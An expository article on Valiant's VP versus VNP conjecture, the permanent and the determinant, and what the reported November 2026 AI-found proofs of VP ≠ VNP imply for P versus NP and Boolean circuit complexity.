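# What the 2026 proofs of VP ≠ VNP imply for P versus NP and Boolean complexity

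## Two models of computation: circuits on bits and circuits on polynomials

Computational complexity theory is the study of how the work a computation takes grows with the size of its input. Its best-known open question, P versus NP, concerns computation on bits. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant posed an algebraic counterpart, VP versus VNP, which concerns computing polynomials using only addition and multiplication. He conjectured that VP and VNP differ. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a computer-checked proof of his conjecture, found by an AI model. P versus NP remains open, and how far the new theorem bears on it depends on the exact definitions of both questions.

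### Finding and counting

A clique in a graph is a set of points in which every two are joined by an edge. The clique problem is to decide, given a graph and a number k, whether the graph contains a clique of k points. Checking a proposed set is quick, since it takes one look-up for each of its k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Searching for a clique is harder because there are many possible sets to consider. A graph of 100 points, for example, has about 1.7 × 10¹³ sets of ten points.

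Scott Aaronson's survey *P =? NP* (2017) defines P as the class of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's length. It defines NP as the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof of polynomial length that a computer can verify in polynomial time. For the clique problem, the proof is the clique itself. Every problem in P is also in NP, and P versus NP is the question of whether every problem in NP is also in P. The clique problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and a polynomial-time translation turns any other NP problem into it. A polynomial-time algorithm for the clique problem would therefore prove that P = NP.

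Polynomials are the standard for fast running times because, as Aaronson explains, they form the smallest class of functions that contains the linear ones and is closed under addition, multiplication and composition, so a fast algorithm that calls another fast algorithm remains fast. The standard is coarse, since a running time can grow faster than every polynomial without being exponential. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture, stronger than P ≠ NP, that a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas takes exponential time. OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted it, as Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

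One can also ask how many cliques of k points a graph has. *The Complexity of Computing the Permanent* (Valiant, 1979) introduced the class #P (pronounced "sharp P") for counting problems of this kind. A function belongs to #P if its value is the number of accepting computations of a polynomial-time machine that may guess. In the clique example, this is the number of guessed sets that pass the check. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, because a nonzero count means that a solution exists. It can be much harder. For example, if a logical formula in n variables joins several clauses by AND, finding an assignment that makes it false is trivial, since violating one clause is enough. But counting those assignments is as hard as anything in #P, because subtracting their number from 2ⁿ gives the number that make the formula true.

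### Boolean circuits and P/poly

A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that maps input bits to output bits. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each input length. A circuit for a clique problem on graphs of n points has n(n − 1)/2 input bits, one for each possible edge.

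P/poly is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve. It contains all of P, because one can unroll the steps of a polynomial-time algorithm into gates. It also contains some problems that no algorithm can solve. For example, suppose no algorithm can decide which whole numbers belong to a certain set, and the problem is to determine whether an input's length is in that set. All inputs of the same length have the same answer, so a trivial circuit for each length can output it. Complexity theorists call this model nonuniform because it can use a different circuit for each input length, without requiring an algorithm to produce the circuits.

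A lower bound for nonuniform circuits is stronger than one for uniform algorithms. A proof that some NP problem lies outside P/poly would show that P ≠ NP, and would also rule out polynomial-size circuits that nobody could construct. Researchers try to prove these stronger bounds because a circuit is a finite object, so they can study it with combinatorial and algebraic methods that are hard to apply to a running program.

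Two smaller classes limit depth as well as size. NC is the class of problems with circuits of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth (at most a fixed power of log n). NC² allows depth of order (log n)². Shallow circuits correspond to fast parallel computation. For example, a circuit can check whether a string has an odd number of ones by combining the bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, finishing after about log n rounds.

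### Algebraic circuits and VP

An algebraic circuit has the same layout, but its wires carry polynomials. The inputs are variables and constants from a field, a number system with the usual four operations, such as the rational numbers or the integers modulo a prime. Each gate adds or multiplies. The circuit can subtract by using the constant −1, but it cannot divide or perform tests such as "if this value is zero, do that". The output is a formal polynomial with definite coefficients.

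An arithmetic circuit can be far smaller than the expanded form of the polynomial it computes. The product (x₁ + y₁)(x₂ + y₂)…(xₙ + yₙ) takes 2n − 1 gates, but multiplying it out gives 2ⁿ terms. Having many terms is therefore not evidence that a polynomial is hard to compute.

VP is the class of polynomial families that have polynomial-size algebraic circuits and whose number of variables and degree also grow at most polynomially. Valiant (1982), in *Reducibility by Algebraic Projections*, called these families "p-computable"; the V in VP honours him. The degree condition excludes polynomials such as x raised to the power 2ᵏ, which a circuit can compute with k multiplications by repeated squaring. At x = 2, its value has more than 2ᵏ binary digits, too many for a computer to write down in reasonable time.

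VP is a nonuniform class, so the circuits for different n need not have anything in common. They may also use any constants from the field without having to compute them. Valiant deliberately left out uniformity and suggested that it might be only "an optional extra" for questions at this level. The natural Boolean counterpart of VP is therefore P/poly rather than P.

### The determinant and the permanent

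Two polynomials in the entries of a square matrix dominate the subject. For a 2×2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), they are

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc.

For a 3×3 matrix with rows (a, b, c), (d, e, f) and (g, h, i), they are

determinant = aei + bfg + cdh − ceg − bdi − afh

permanent = aei + bfg + cdh + ceg + bdi + afh.

In general, each product takes one entry from each row and each column of an n × n matrix, and there are n! such products. The permanent is the sum of all of them, while the determinant adds half and subtracts the other half. *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) gives the example of a 3 × 3 matrix with the entries 1 to 9 in order. The three products that the determinant adds total 225, and so do the three it subtracts, so the determinant is 0 and the permanent is 450.

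The determinant is in VP. Gaussian elimination, the method that students learn, takes about n³ steps but divides by matrix entries and has to check that they are not zero. As the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, an algorithm of Berkowitz from 1984 manages with additions and multiplications alone. It works through the characteristic polynomial det(λI − A), whose constant term is the determinant of A, up to sign. Split A into its top-left entry a, the rest of the first row R, the rest of the first column C, and the remaining block M. Suppose the coefficients for M are already there. To get those for A, multiply them by a matrix whose first column is

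1, −a, −RC, −RMC, −RM²C, …, −RMⁿ⁻²C

and whose later columns repeat this list, each shifted one place further down. For the 2×2 matrix above, M is the single entry d, with coefficients 1 and −d. The columns are (1, −a, −bc) and (0, 1, −a), and the result is 1, −(a + d), ad − bc. The last entry is the determinant. For a block of size k the products in the list cost about k³ operations, so working up from a single entry to the full matrix takes a circuit of about n⁴ gates.

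No similar method is available for the permanent. If we add row i of a matrix to row j, the new permanent equals the old one plus the permanent of the matrix in which a copy of row i replaces row j. The determinant follows the same rule, but a matrix with two equal rows has determinant zero, so the extra term vanishes and elimination can continue. In the permanent of such a matrix, the products come in equal pairs that add instead of cancelling, so extra terms accumulate with each row operation.

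The best known circuits for the permanent of an n × n matrix have size about 2ⁿ. For n = 30, that is about a billion operations, while the full expansion has about 2.7 × 10³² products. Berkowitz's method for the determinant takes on the order of n⁴ operations, and n⁴ is 810,000 when n = 30.

Mathematicians tried to relate the permanent to the determinant long before computers existed. *Valiant's Permanent Contributions* (2011), a post on Richard Lipton's blog, traces the problem back to 1913, when George Pólya asked whether changing the signs of some entries could turn the permanent into the determinant. This works for 2×2 matrices, where replacing b with −b changes the determinant from ad − bc to ad + bc, which is the permanent, but it doesn't work for 3×3 matrices. The products aei, bfg and cdh together use each of the nine entries once, and so do ceg, bdi and afh. The product of the nine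 sign changes would therefore have to be +1 to preserve the first three products and −1 to flip the other three, which is impossible. This leaves open whether the permanent of a small matrix might be the determinant of a much larger one, and Valiant's theory turned that into a question about computation.

### A sum in place of "there exists"

VNP contains the families that arise when one adds up a VP polynomial over all 0/1 values of some of its variables:

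f(x) = Σ g(x, e), summed over all strings e of m zeros and ones,

where g is in VP and m grows at most polynomially with n. Valiant called these families "p-definable". Every family in VP qualifies, since g need not depend on e at all. VP versus VNP is the question whether VNP contains anything more. The sum has 2ᵐ terms, so adding them one by one takes exponentially many gates, and the question is whether some shorter route always exists.

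Orzel, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *The Algebraic Cost of a Boolean Sum*, set the two problems side by side in these terms. P versus NP is about the power of "there exists" over exponentially many strings; VP versus VNP is about the power of a sum over them. Cliques show the parallel. Let the variable xᵢⱼ stand for the edge between points i and j, and let a string e select a set of points, with eᵢ = 1 if point i is in it. The product of the factors

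1 − eᵢeⱼ + eᵢeⱼxᵢⱼ

over all pairs of points leaves exactly the edge variables inside the selected set. When the variables are 0 or 1, it equals 1 if the set is a clique and 0 if it is not. Deciding whether a clique of k points exists means asking whether some e with k ones gives the value 1. Adding the product up over all such e gives a polynomial in VNP, and over the rational numbers its value is the number of cliques.

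| | Computation on bits | Computation on polynomials |
|---|---|---|
| Gates | AND, OR, NOT | addition, multiplication |
| Easy class | P (with circuits: P/poly) | VP |
| Larger class | NP | VNP |
| Extra power | "there exists" a string | sum over all strings |
| A complete example | clique | permanent, except in characteristic 2 |

Despite its name, VNP is closer to #P than to NP, because a sum over candidate solutions counts them. Fortnow therefore states the Boolean analogue of VP ≠ VNP in terms of #P. Summation also behaves differently from NP's "there exists" when repeated. Valiant proved that applying the sum twice gives nothing beyond VNP, since a sum of sums is one sum over both sets of variables. Two "there exists" in a row also merge into one, but a negation between them produces "for all", and alternating the two gives a hierarchy of classes above NP that nobody has shown to collapse.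 Nobody has shown that an answer to VP versus VNP decides P versus NP, or the reverse.

### Why the permanent stands for all of VNP

The permanent belongs to VNP by a formula that Herbert Ryser published in 1963. In the notation of sums over 0/1 strings, it is

perm(A) = Σ (2e₁ − 1)…(2eₙ − 1) · (row 1 · e)…(row n · e),

where "row i · e" is the sum of those entries of row i whose columns e selects. Each term takes about 2n² operations. For the 2×2 matrix the four strings contribute (a + b)(c + d), −ac, −bd and 0, and these add up to ad + bc.

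Valiant proved in 1979 that the permanent is also complete for VNP, meaning that every polynomial family in VNP is a projection of the permanent of a matrix of polynomial size. A projection replaces each variable of a polynomial with a variable or a constant. For example, x² + y is a projection of the 2×2 permanent ad + bc, obtained by replacing a and d with x, b with 1, and c with y. A small circuit for the permanent would therefore yield small circuits for everything in VNP, so VP = VNP if and only if the permanent is in VP.

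Orzel and colleagues give a short proof of completeness, over fields such as the rational numbers, that also shows where the determinant fails. It starts from the known fact that the polynomial g inside the sum can be taken to be a formula, a circuit in which each intermediate result is used only once. A formula of size s can be written as either the permanent or the determinant of a matrix with s + 1 rows. The remaining step is to absorb the sum over e into the matrix, one variable at a time. It is enough to handle a variable y that appears in two entries, say the first two on the diagonal.

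Setting y to 1 instead of 0 adds three smaller permanents to the original one: those of the matrix without its first row and column, without its second row and column, and without both. The sum over y = 0 and y = 1 is therefore twice the permanent at y = 0, plus these three. Attaching a fixed 3×3 block of numbers to the matrix gives a larger matrix whose permanent is exactly this sum. Each such variable therefore adds three rows and columns, whatever the size of the matrix. For an n×n determinant, Orzel and colleagues proved that any matrix whose determinant equals the corresponding sum has at least 2(n − 2) rows. The size nearly doubles, and if it doubles again for each further variable, it grows exponentially. Their result rules out this way of proving the determinant complete, but not every other way, so it did not separate VP from VNP.

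The permanent is complete over every field whose characteristic is not 2. The characteristic of a field is the number of times one must add 1 to itself to reach 0, or zero if that never happens, as with the rational numbers. In characteristic 2, 1 + 1 = 0, so −1 = 1 and the permanent equals the determinant. The permanent is then in VP, and it could be complete only if VP and VNP were equal. The 3×3 block above cannot be used in characteristic 2 because its entries include ½, which does not exist where 2 = 0. VP versus VNP is still a meaningful question there, but it needs another complete polynomial. The Hamiltonian cycle polynomial, which is the sum over all tours that visit every point of a graph once, is complete over every field.

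Valiant had also found that the permanent of a matrix of numbers is hard for ordinary computers to compute. If the rows of a 0/1 matrix stand for workers and the columns for jobs, with a 1 wherever a worker can do a job, the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job. Deciding whether such an assignment exists takes polynomial time, but counting the assignments is #P-complete, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would solve every problem in #P in polynomial time.

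Valiant's proof turns a logical formula F into a matrix with small integer entries whose permanent is the number of satisfying assignments of F times a known power of 4. Each satisfying assignment contributes that power of 4 to the permanent, and all unwanted contributions cancel. The power of 4 is zero modulo 2, so the proof does not imply hardness for the permanent modulo 2, which is easy to compute. Elimination also works modulo any fixed power of two, because the extra terms it produces contain more and more pairs of equal rows, and a matrix with k separate pairs of equal rows has a permanent divisible by 2ᵏ. For k ≥ 2, Valiant's algorithm computes the permanent modulo 2ᵏ in about n⁴ᵏ⁻³ steps. He also gave evidence that the permanent is hard modulo every number that is not a power of two.

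### Why the algebraic question looked easier

The similarity between the formulas for the permanent and the determinant gave Valiant a test for proof methods. He knew of no other pair of functions with such similar expressions and such different apparent complexity. Some researchers at the time hoped to prove lower bounds by scoring each intermediate result in a computation by the form of its expression. Valiant observed that any score that could separate P from NP this way would have to distinguish the permanent from the determinant. A theory of polynomials allowed researchers to work on that problem separately, and Fortnow credits Valiant with suggesting that algebra might make the two easier to distinguish.

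There are several reasons to expect the algebraic separation to be easier to prove. Polynomials have structure that functions on bits don't readily offer, such as degrees, derivatives and the ranks of associated matrices. Algebraic circuits can also do less than programs that inspect and rearrange individual bits. Amir Shpilka, who works on algebraic circuits, gave another reason in Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove That Certain Problems Are Truly Hard* (2022). He said that VNP problems are harder than NP problems, and that "proving that it's hard should be easier". For example, counting the cliques in a graph includes deciding whether there is one.

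Valiant went further in his 1992 essay *Why is Boolean Complexity Theory so Difficult?*, arguing that any proof of P ≠ NP through circuits would have to come after analogous results for arithmetic circuits. On this view, VP ≠ VNP had to be proved before circuits could be used to prove P ≠ NP, but proving it would not necessarily be enough.

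## What was proved in November 2026, and how strong the bound is

Anthropic's paper, *VP ≠ VNP over every field*, has the company's AI model Claude as its only author. Its main theorem is a lower bound for the permanent. There is a constant c > 0 such that, for all large n, every algebraic circuit for the permanent of an n × n matrix has at least

2^(c·(log n)^(4/3))

gates, with logarithms to base 2. Complexity theorists write this as 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)), where Ω stands for "at least some constant times". OpenAI's paper, *VP and VNP are different*, appeared less than four hours later. As Aaronson reports, its bound has the same form, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

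Either bound is enough to separate VP from VNP. A polynomial nᵈ equals 2^(d·log n), and both (log n)^(5/4) and (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceed d·log n for every constant d. The permanent therefore has no polynomial-size circuits, so it is not in VP, but Ryser's formula shows that it is in VNP.

For the permanent, both bounds hold over every field whose characteristic is not 2. In characteristic 2, the permanent is easy to compute. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese report on the two papers, notes that a proof in this case needs another polynomial. The Hamiltonian cycle polynomial can be used instead.

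OpenAI's bound also covers border circuits, which only have to approximate a polynomial as closely as one likes. Approximation can be cheaper than exact computation. Over the rational numbers, for example, no combination of two cubes of linear expressions equals x²y. But the left side of

((x + εy)³ − x³) / 3ε = x²y + εxy² + ε²y³/3

is such a combination, and it approaches x²y as ε shrinks to zero. Both companies released versions of their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic's has about 73,000 lines and OpenAI's about 440,000. According to 新智元, OpenAI's Lean version covers exact circuits only, so the border bound rests on the written proof.

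### How fast the bound grows

With c = 1, Anthropic's bound is n to the power (log n)^(1/3), because (log n)^(4/3) is log n times (log n)^(1/3). This exponent grows without limit, but slowly. It reaches 3 at n = 2²⁷, about 134 million, and 10 at n = 2¹⁰⁰⁰. With a smaller c it grows more slowly, and at c = 1/10 it reaches 3 only at n = 2^27,000. The theorem describes asymptotic growth and gives no useful gate count for a matrix that a computer could store.

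The bound is still a large advance on earlier ones. A circuit for the permanent has to read all n² entries, so it trivially needs at least n² − 1 gates. For general algebraic circuits, the best methods had dated from work by Volker Strassen in 1973 and by Walter Baur and Strassen in 1983, and they gained little over the trivial bound. Then an internal OpenAI model proved a bound of order n² log log n. Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, a post of August 2026, picked it as the most exciting of ten new results from that model. At n = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the extra factor log log n is about 10, while Anthropic's bound with c = 1 exceeds n² by a factor of n⁸.

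The bound is still far below the size of the best known circuits, which is about 2ⁿ. At n = 2²⁷, Anthropic's bound with c = 1 is 2⁸¹ gates, while the best known circuits have about 2^134,000,000.

### Quasipolynomial circuits remain possible

A function is quasipolynomial if it is at most 2 raised to a fixed power of log n. Both November bounds are quasipolynomial, so they do not exclude, for example, circuits of size 2^((log n)³) for the permanent. For n = 2²⁰, about a million, such a circuit would have 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ gates, while the best known circuit has roughly 2^1,000,000. Peter Bürgisser's extended version of Valiant's hypothesis, that the permanent has no quasipolynomial-size circuits, is still open.

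OpenAI improved the bound a day later, in *Circuit lower bounds for Hamiltonian cycle and the permanent*. Zhou (2026) reports the new bound as 2^Ω((log n)²/(log log n)²) in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*. It holds for the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial and, outside characteristic 2, for the permanent. The table compares the three bounds with every unknown constant set to 1.

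| n | OpenAI, 23 November | Anthropic, 23 November | OpenAI, 24 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^27 | n^2.3 | n^3 | n^1.2 |
| 2^1,000 | n^5.6 | n^10 | n^10 |
| 2^1,000,000 | n^32 | n^100 | n^2,500 |

The later bound exceeds the earlier one only for very large n, and at n = 2²⁷ it is below even the trivial n². Its growth is close to 2^((log n)²), which improves considerably on 2^((log n)^(4/3)) but is still quasipolynomial.

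### Price lists for tensors

Anthropic's proof uses a variant of the asymptotic spectrum, a theory that Strassen developed from 1986 to study matrix multiplication. The theory is about tensors, which here are the arrays of coefficients of polynomials that are linear in each of several blocks of variables. For example, the trace of the matrix product ABC is the sum of all products aᵢⱼbⱼₖcₖᵢ, and it is linear in each of three blocks, the entries of A, B and C.

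Strassen asked when linear substitutions within each block can turn one tensor into another. The unit of comparison is the diagonal tensor of size r, which for three blocks is

u₁v₁w₁ + u₂v₂w₂ + … + uᵣvᵣwᵣ.

The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of separate products needed to write it as a sum. The asymptotic theory concerns the rank of high powers of a tensor, disregarding any overhead that becomes negligible per copy.

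A point of the asymptotic spectrum works like a price list. It assigns a number to every tensor under four rules:

- Substitution never raises a price.
- The price of a product of tensors is the product of their prices.
- The price of two tensors placed side by side, in separate variables, is the sum of their prices.
- The diagonal tensor of size r costs r.

Spectral points are certain functions that assign a number to each tensor. By Strassen's duality theorem, a tensor U can be converted asymptotically into a tensor T exactly when no spectral point is larger on T than on U. A single spectral point that is larger on T therefore proves that the conversion is impossible. If there is none, the conversion exists, even if nobody has found it. The largest value that any spectral point takes on T is the asymptotic rank of T. For two blocks of variables, a tensor is a matrix, and the only spectral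 point is the ordinary rank.

Strassen's theory does not directly measure circuit size, because rank counts every product separately, while a circuit can reuse intermediate results. For example, the trace of a product of 100 q × q matrices has asymptotic rank q¹⁰⁰. But a circuit can multiply the matrices one after another, so its size grows only about as fast as that of a circuit for a single matrix multiplication, which is q^(9/4) by results from October and November 2026.

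Rank can still give lower bounds for circuits, in a different way. As Zhou explains, a small circuit decomposes into a limited number of terms, each of which has low rank across some balanced division of the blocks into two groups. To compute this rank, one arranges the coefficients in a matrix with rows for one group and columns for the other. A polynomial is hard if no small number of such terms can add up to it. The complication is that different terms may use different divisions. Take the polynomial

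(x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ)(z₁w₁ + … + zₙwₙ).

If x and z are in one group and y and w in the other, the rank is n². If x and y are together, the rank is 1. A circuit needs only 4n − 1 gates however the variables are grouped, so high rank across one division doesn't prove that a polynomial needs a large circuit. The November proofs work with sums over the labellings of a graph, and for these they have to control the rank across many divisions at once.

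According to Fortnow's post on Computational Complexity, Anthropic's argument uses the variant of the asymptotic spectrum to split the problem into two cases. A rank argument closes one and a diagonalization closes the other. Strassen's duality makes such a split natural. Either some assignment of values places the hard sum above anything small circuits can supply, which a rank argument can use, or no such assignment exists and there must be a more efficient way to do the computation. The second case is probably the source of the "compression" or "shortening" that Aaronson noticed in both papers, where it comes before the diagonalization.

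Diagonalization means constructing an object that differs from every item on a list. Georg Cantor used it to show that no list contains all infinite sequences of digits. Taking the first digit of the first sequence, the second digit of the second, and so on, and changing each one gives a sequence that is not on the list. In complexity theory, the list consists of fast algorithms or small circuits. It is difficult to keep the construction's use of computational resources low enough for the result to stay in the larger class, but a strong compression can make this possible. Aaronson expects diagonalization to let the proofs avoid one of the known barriers to lower bounds.

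It is less clear how much the two proofs differ. Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar, but stressed how little he had understood so far. 新智元 describes two separate routes, one in a 70-page paper from Anthropic and the other in a 30-page paper from OpenAI. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the papers share some ideas but differ at key steps. It also cites the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur, who considered the advance far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques.

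### A derivation from complete graphs

Huanyi Zhou of Tsinghua University derived VP ≠ VNP again within days, using polynomials that are easy to write down. Each polynomial is defined from a graph of k points in which every two points are joined by an edge, and each edge receives one of q labels. Each point has a separate variable for every possible combination of labels on its k − 1 edges, which makes n = q^(k−1) variables per point. A labelling of the whole graph therefore determines one variable at each point, and the polynomial is the sum, over all labellings, of the product of these k variables.

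For k = 3 it is the trace of a product of three q × q matrices. In general it has q^(k(k−1)/2) terms, which is n^(k/2), so adding them one by one takes far more operations as k grows. Zhou proved that for fixed k the best circuits have size about n^γ, where γ is at least of order √k and at most of order k/√(log k). Circuits can therefore be smaller than the full sum of terms, but no fixed power of n bounds their size for every k.

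The lower bound uses weights that come from geometry. OpenAI had shown, in manuscripts of 24 November, that the blocks of a tensor can be placed at points in space so that their positions give valid weights. The logarithm of the weight of a label shared by two blocks is proportional to the distance between them. Zhou splits each vertex of the graph into one piece for every edge that meets it, and places the two pieces belonging to an edge at opposite vectors, v and −v. When the vertices are divided into two groups, the sum of the vectors in one group depends only on the edges that cross the division, because an edge inside the group contributes v − v = 0. A suitable choice of vectors makes this sum long for every balanced division at once, so the bound holds whichever divisions a circuit uses.

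For large q, the resulting lower bound on the cost is q to the power √(k·s(k − s)/2), where s is k/3 rounded up. This is about q³³⁵, or n^3.4, for k = 100, and about n³³ for k = 10,000.

The sums are in VNP because a small circuit can select the matching variables when the labels are written in bits. A single family in VNP can include such sums for larger and larger k. If VP equalled VNP, that family would have circuits whose size is at most some fixed power of the number of variables. The lower bound for sufficiently large k contradicts this, so VP ≠ VNP.

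Letting k grow at a suitable rate gives a family in N variables that needs circuits of size 2^Ω((log N)^(3/2)/(log log N)^(1/4)), over every field and even for border circuits. Outside characteristic 2, a bound of the same form holds for the permanent. The permanent is complete for VNP, so the sum is a projection of the permanent of a matrix of size polynomial in N, which changes log N only by a constant factor. The bound is stronger than both results of 23 November and weaker than OpenAI's of 24 November. Zhou's argument takes its geometric theorems from OpenAI, so it is not an independent confirmation.

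These sums cannot prove the extended hypothesis. Every edge has at least two possible labels, so n is at least 2^(k−1) and k is at most 1 + log n. The number of terms, n^(k/2), is therefore at most about 2^((log n)²/2), so a circuit of quasipolynomial size can add them all. Proving that the permanent has no quasipolynomial-size circuits will require a different kind of hard polynomial.

### The permanent as a determinant

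The theorem also settles the question that grew out of Pólya's 1913 problem. Aaronson points out that if the permanent of an n × n matrix A equals the determinant of an m × m matrix B, and each entry of B is a constant plus a linear combination of the entries of A, then m must be at least 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)).

This follows from Berkowitz's algorithm. Computing the entries of B takes at most about 2n²m² gates, and computing the determinant takes about m⁴ more. A small B would therefore give a small circuit for the permanent. When m is at least n, the total is at most about 3m⁴, so m is at least roughly the fourth root of the circuit bound. Taking a fourth root only divides the constant c by 4. The earlier result in this direction was the OpenAI manuscript *A cubic permanent–determinant lower bound*, which Fortnow (2026) listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* in October.

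The corollary is weaker than the theorem because circuits may be more powerful than determinants. Valiant proved that the determinant is complete for a class smaller than VNP, as *Completeness classes in algebraic complexity theory* (2024) describes, but nobody has shown that this class contains all of VP.

The permanent-versus-determinant question was the first target of Geometric Complexity Theory, a programme that Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni began in 2001. They hoped to approach P versus NP through algebraic geometry and representation theory, the study of symmetry using matrices. Their version of the question is harder than Valiant's because it allows approximation. *On algebraic branching programs of small width* describes the aim as showing that some families in VNP are not even limits of families in the determinant's class. OpenAI's border bound implies this, because if determinants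 of polynomial-size matrices could approximate the permanent, polynomial-size circuits could too, which the bound rules out.

Neither company's proof uses Mulmuley and Sohoni's programme. Anthropic's contains essentially no algebraic geometry, and Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that he could not say what this means for the programme's future. Mathematicians had already proved that the kind of evidence Mulmuley and Sohoni first hoped to find cannot yield a superpolynomial bound.

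## The known transfer: hard Boolean problems imply hard polynomials

The main known link between Valiant's conjecture and computation on bits is a theorem from Peter Bürgisser's *Cook's versus Valiant's hypothesis* (2000): if VP = VNP, then NC equals the nonuniform version of the polynomial hierarchy. The polynomial hierarchy contains every problem that can be stated with a fixed number of alternations between "there exists" and "for all", followed by a polynomial-time check. In the nonuniform version, polynomial-size circuits carry out the check. The hierarchy includes NP, so if VP = VNP, small and shallow circuits would solve every NP problem.

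The theorem holds over finite fields without further assumptions. For fields of characteristic zero, such as the rational or complex numbers, Bürgisser also assumed a generalized Riemann hypothesis, which limits how irregularly certain primes are distributed.

### From bits to polynomials

A polynomial over the two-element field, where 1 + 1 = 0, has the value 0 or 1 at every 0/1 input, so it defines a Boolean function. The Boolean part of an algebraic class over this field is the set of functions that its polynomials define. Bürgisser showed that the Boolean part of VP lies in NC² and that the Boolean part of VNP is ⊕P/poly (pronounced "parity P"), two results that *Symmetric Determinantal Representation of Formulas and Weakly Skew Circuits* (2010) also uses. The class ⊕P/poly consists of the problems whose answer is yes exactly when a small circuit accepts an odd number of proofs.

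The result for VNP requires a translation of Boolean circuits into polynomials. On 0/1 inputs, NOT u equals 1 − u, u AND v equals uv, and u OR v equals u + v − uv. But replacing the gates one by one can double the degree at every level, and a circuit of depth n may then give a polynomial of degree 2ⁿ, which is too high for VP. The sum in the definition of VNP avoids this. Introduce a new variable for the value of each gate. For an AND gate with inputs u and v and proposed value w, the expression

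w·uv + (1 − w)(1 − uv)

is 1 if w is correct and 0 if it is not. Similar expressions check the other gates. Multiply all the checks together, and multiply the result by the variable for the output gate. For a given input and a given proof, only one choice of gate values passes every check, so the sum over all choices is 1 if the circuit accepts the proof and 0 otherwise. Summing over all proofs as well gives the number of accepted proofs. For a circuit with s gates, the degree is at most 3s + 1. Over the two-element field, the value of the sum is the parity of the count.

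### From parity to "there exists"

Parity does not directly show whether a proof exists, because two proofs give the same parity as none. In 1986 Valiant and Vijay Vazirani got around this by filtering the proofs at random. If an input has between 2ᵏ and 2ᵏ⁺¹ proofs, they impose k + 2 random conditions. Each condition requires the number of ones in a random subset of the proof's bits to be even or odd, as decided by a coin flip. Each removes about half of the remaining proofs, and with probability at least 1/8 exactly one proof survives them all, which makes the parity odd. If the input has no proofs, the parity is always even.

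A nonuniform circuit does not need the randomness. If we choose 6n filters independently for each possible k, the probability that all of them fail on a given input is at most (7/8)⁶ⁿ, which is less than 2⁻ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ inputs of n bits, so some fixed list of filters works for all of them. A circuit can have this list built in, even if nobody knows how to find it. Every problem in NP/poly, the nonuniform version of NP, therefore reduces to polynomially many parity questions. The argument also works with counts modulo any other prime, because 1 is nonzero modulo every prime, so the theorem extends to the other finite fields.

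### Making the circuits shallow

If VP = VNP, the polynomials that count proofs have polynomial-size algebraic circuits. These circuits might be deep, but a 1983 theorem of Valiant and three co-authors gives equivalent shallow ones. As stated in *Completeness classes in algebraic complexity theory*, the theorem converts a circuit of size s for a polynomial of degree d into one of size O(d⁶s³) and depth O(log d · log(sd)). If s and d are polynomial in n, the depth is O((log n)²).

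The simplest case is the product x₁x₂…xₙ. Multiplying the variables one after another takes depth n − 1, while multiplying in pairs takes depth about log n. In general, each stage of the construction doubles the degree the circuit can reach, so about log d stages are enough to reach degree d. Nobody has proved a comparable theorem for general Boolean circuits, where degree does not limit the computation in this way.

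Over the two-element field, multiplication is AND and addition is exclusive OR, so the shallow algebraic circuit becomes a Boolean circuit gate by gate. Over a larger finite field, each element takes a fixed number of bits and each gate becomes a small block of Boolean gates. NC² would therefore contain NP/poly, which includes P/poly.

The rest of the hierarchy follows one quantifier at a time. In a problem of the form "there is a y such that for all z a check succeeds", the inner part, "for all z a check succeeds", is the negation of an NP problem, so a small circuit can replace it. Another small circuit can then replace the remaining "there is a y". The number of quantifiers is fixed, so the final circuit still has polynomial size.

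### Large numbers and arbitrary constants

In characteristic zero, the permanent of a 0/1 matrix is the count itself rather than its remainder. An algebraic circuit can produce enormous intermediate numbers by repeated squaring. A Boolean circuit that simulates it can avoid them by computing only remainders modulo a prime p. The permanent of an n × n 0/1 matrix is at most n!, so if p is larger than n!, the remainder equals the permanent. For n = 30, a 109-bit prime is enough.

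The constants are harder to deal with, because an algebraic circuit over the complex numbers may contain √2, π or any other number with infinitely many digits, and a Boolean circuit cannot store them. Bürgisser removed them with a method that Pascal Koiran had developed for deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a complex solution.

Suppose, for example, that a circuit computes 2x₁x₂ as (√2·x₁)(√2·x₂). If we replace √2 with an unknown y and require the circuit to give the right value at each of the four 0/1 inputs, three of the resulting equations are 0 = 0 and the fourth is y² = 2. This equation has no solution modulo 5, where the only squares are 0, 1 and 4, but y = 3 solves it modulo 7, because 9 leaves the remainder 2. So 3 can replace √2 if the circuit calculates modulo 7.

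Koiran and Perifel, in *VPSPACE and a Transfer Theorem over the Reals*, apply the same steps to a general circuit. They replace all its constants with unknowns and write one equation for each of the 2ⁿ possible 0/1 inputs. The original constants solve this system over the complex numbers. If the system also has a solution modulo some prime p with polynomially many bits, a polynomial-size Boolean circuit can store p and the new constants and do all its arithmetic modulo p. Nobody has to write out or solve the exponentially many equations, because a nonuniform circuit only requires that suitable constants exist.

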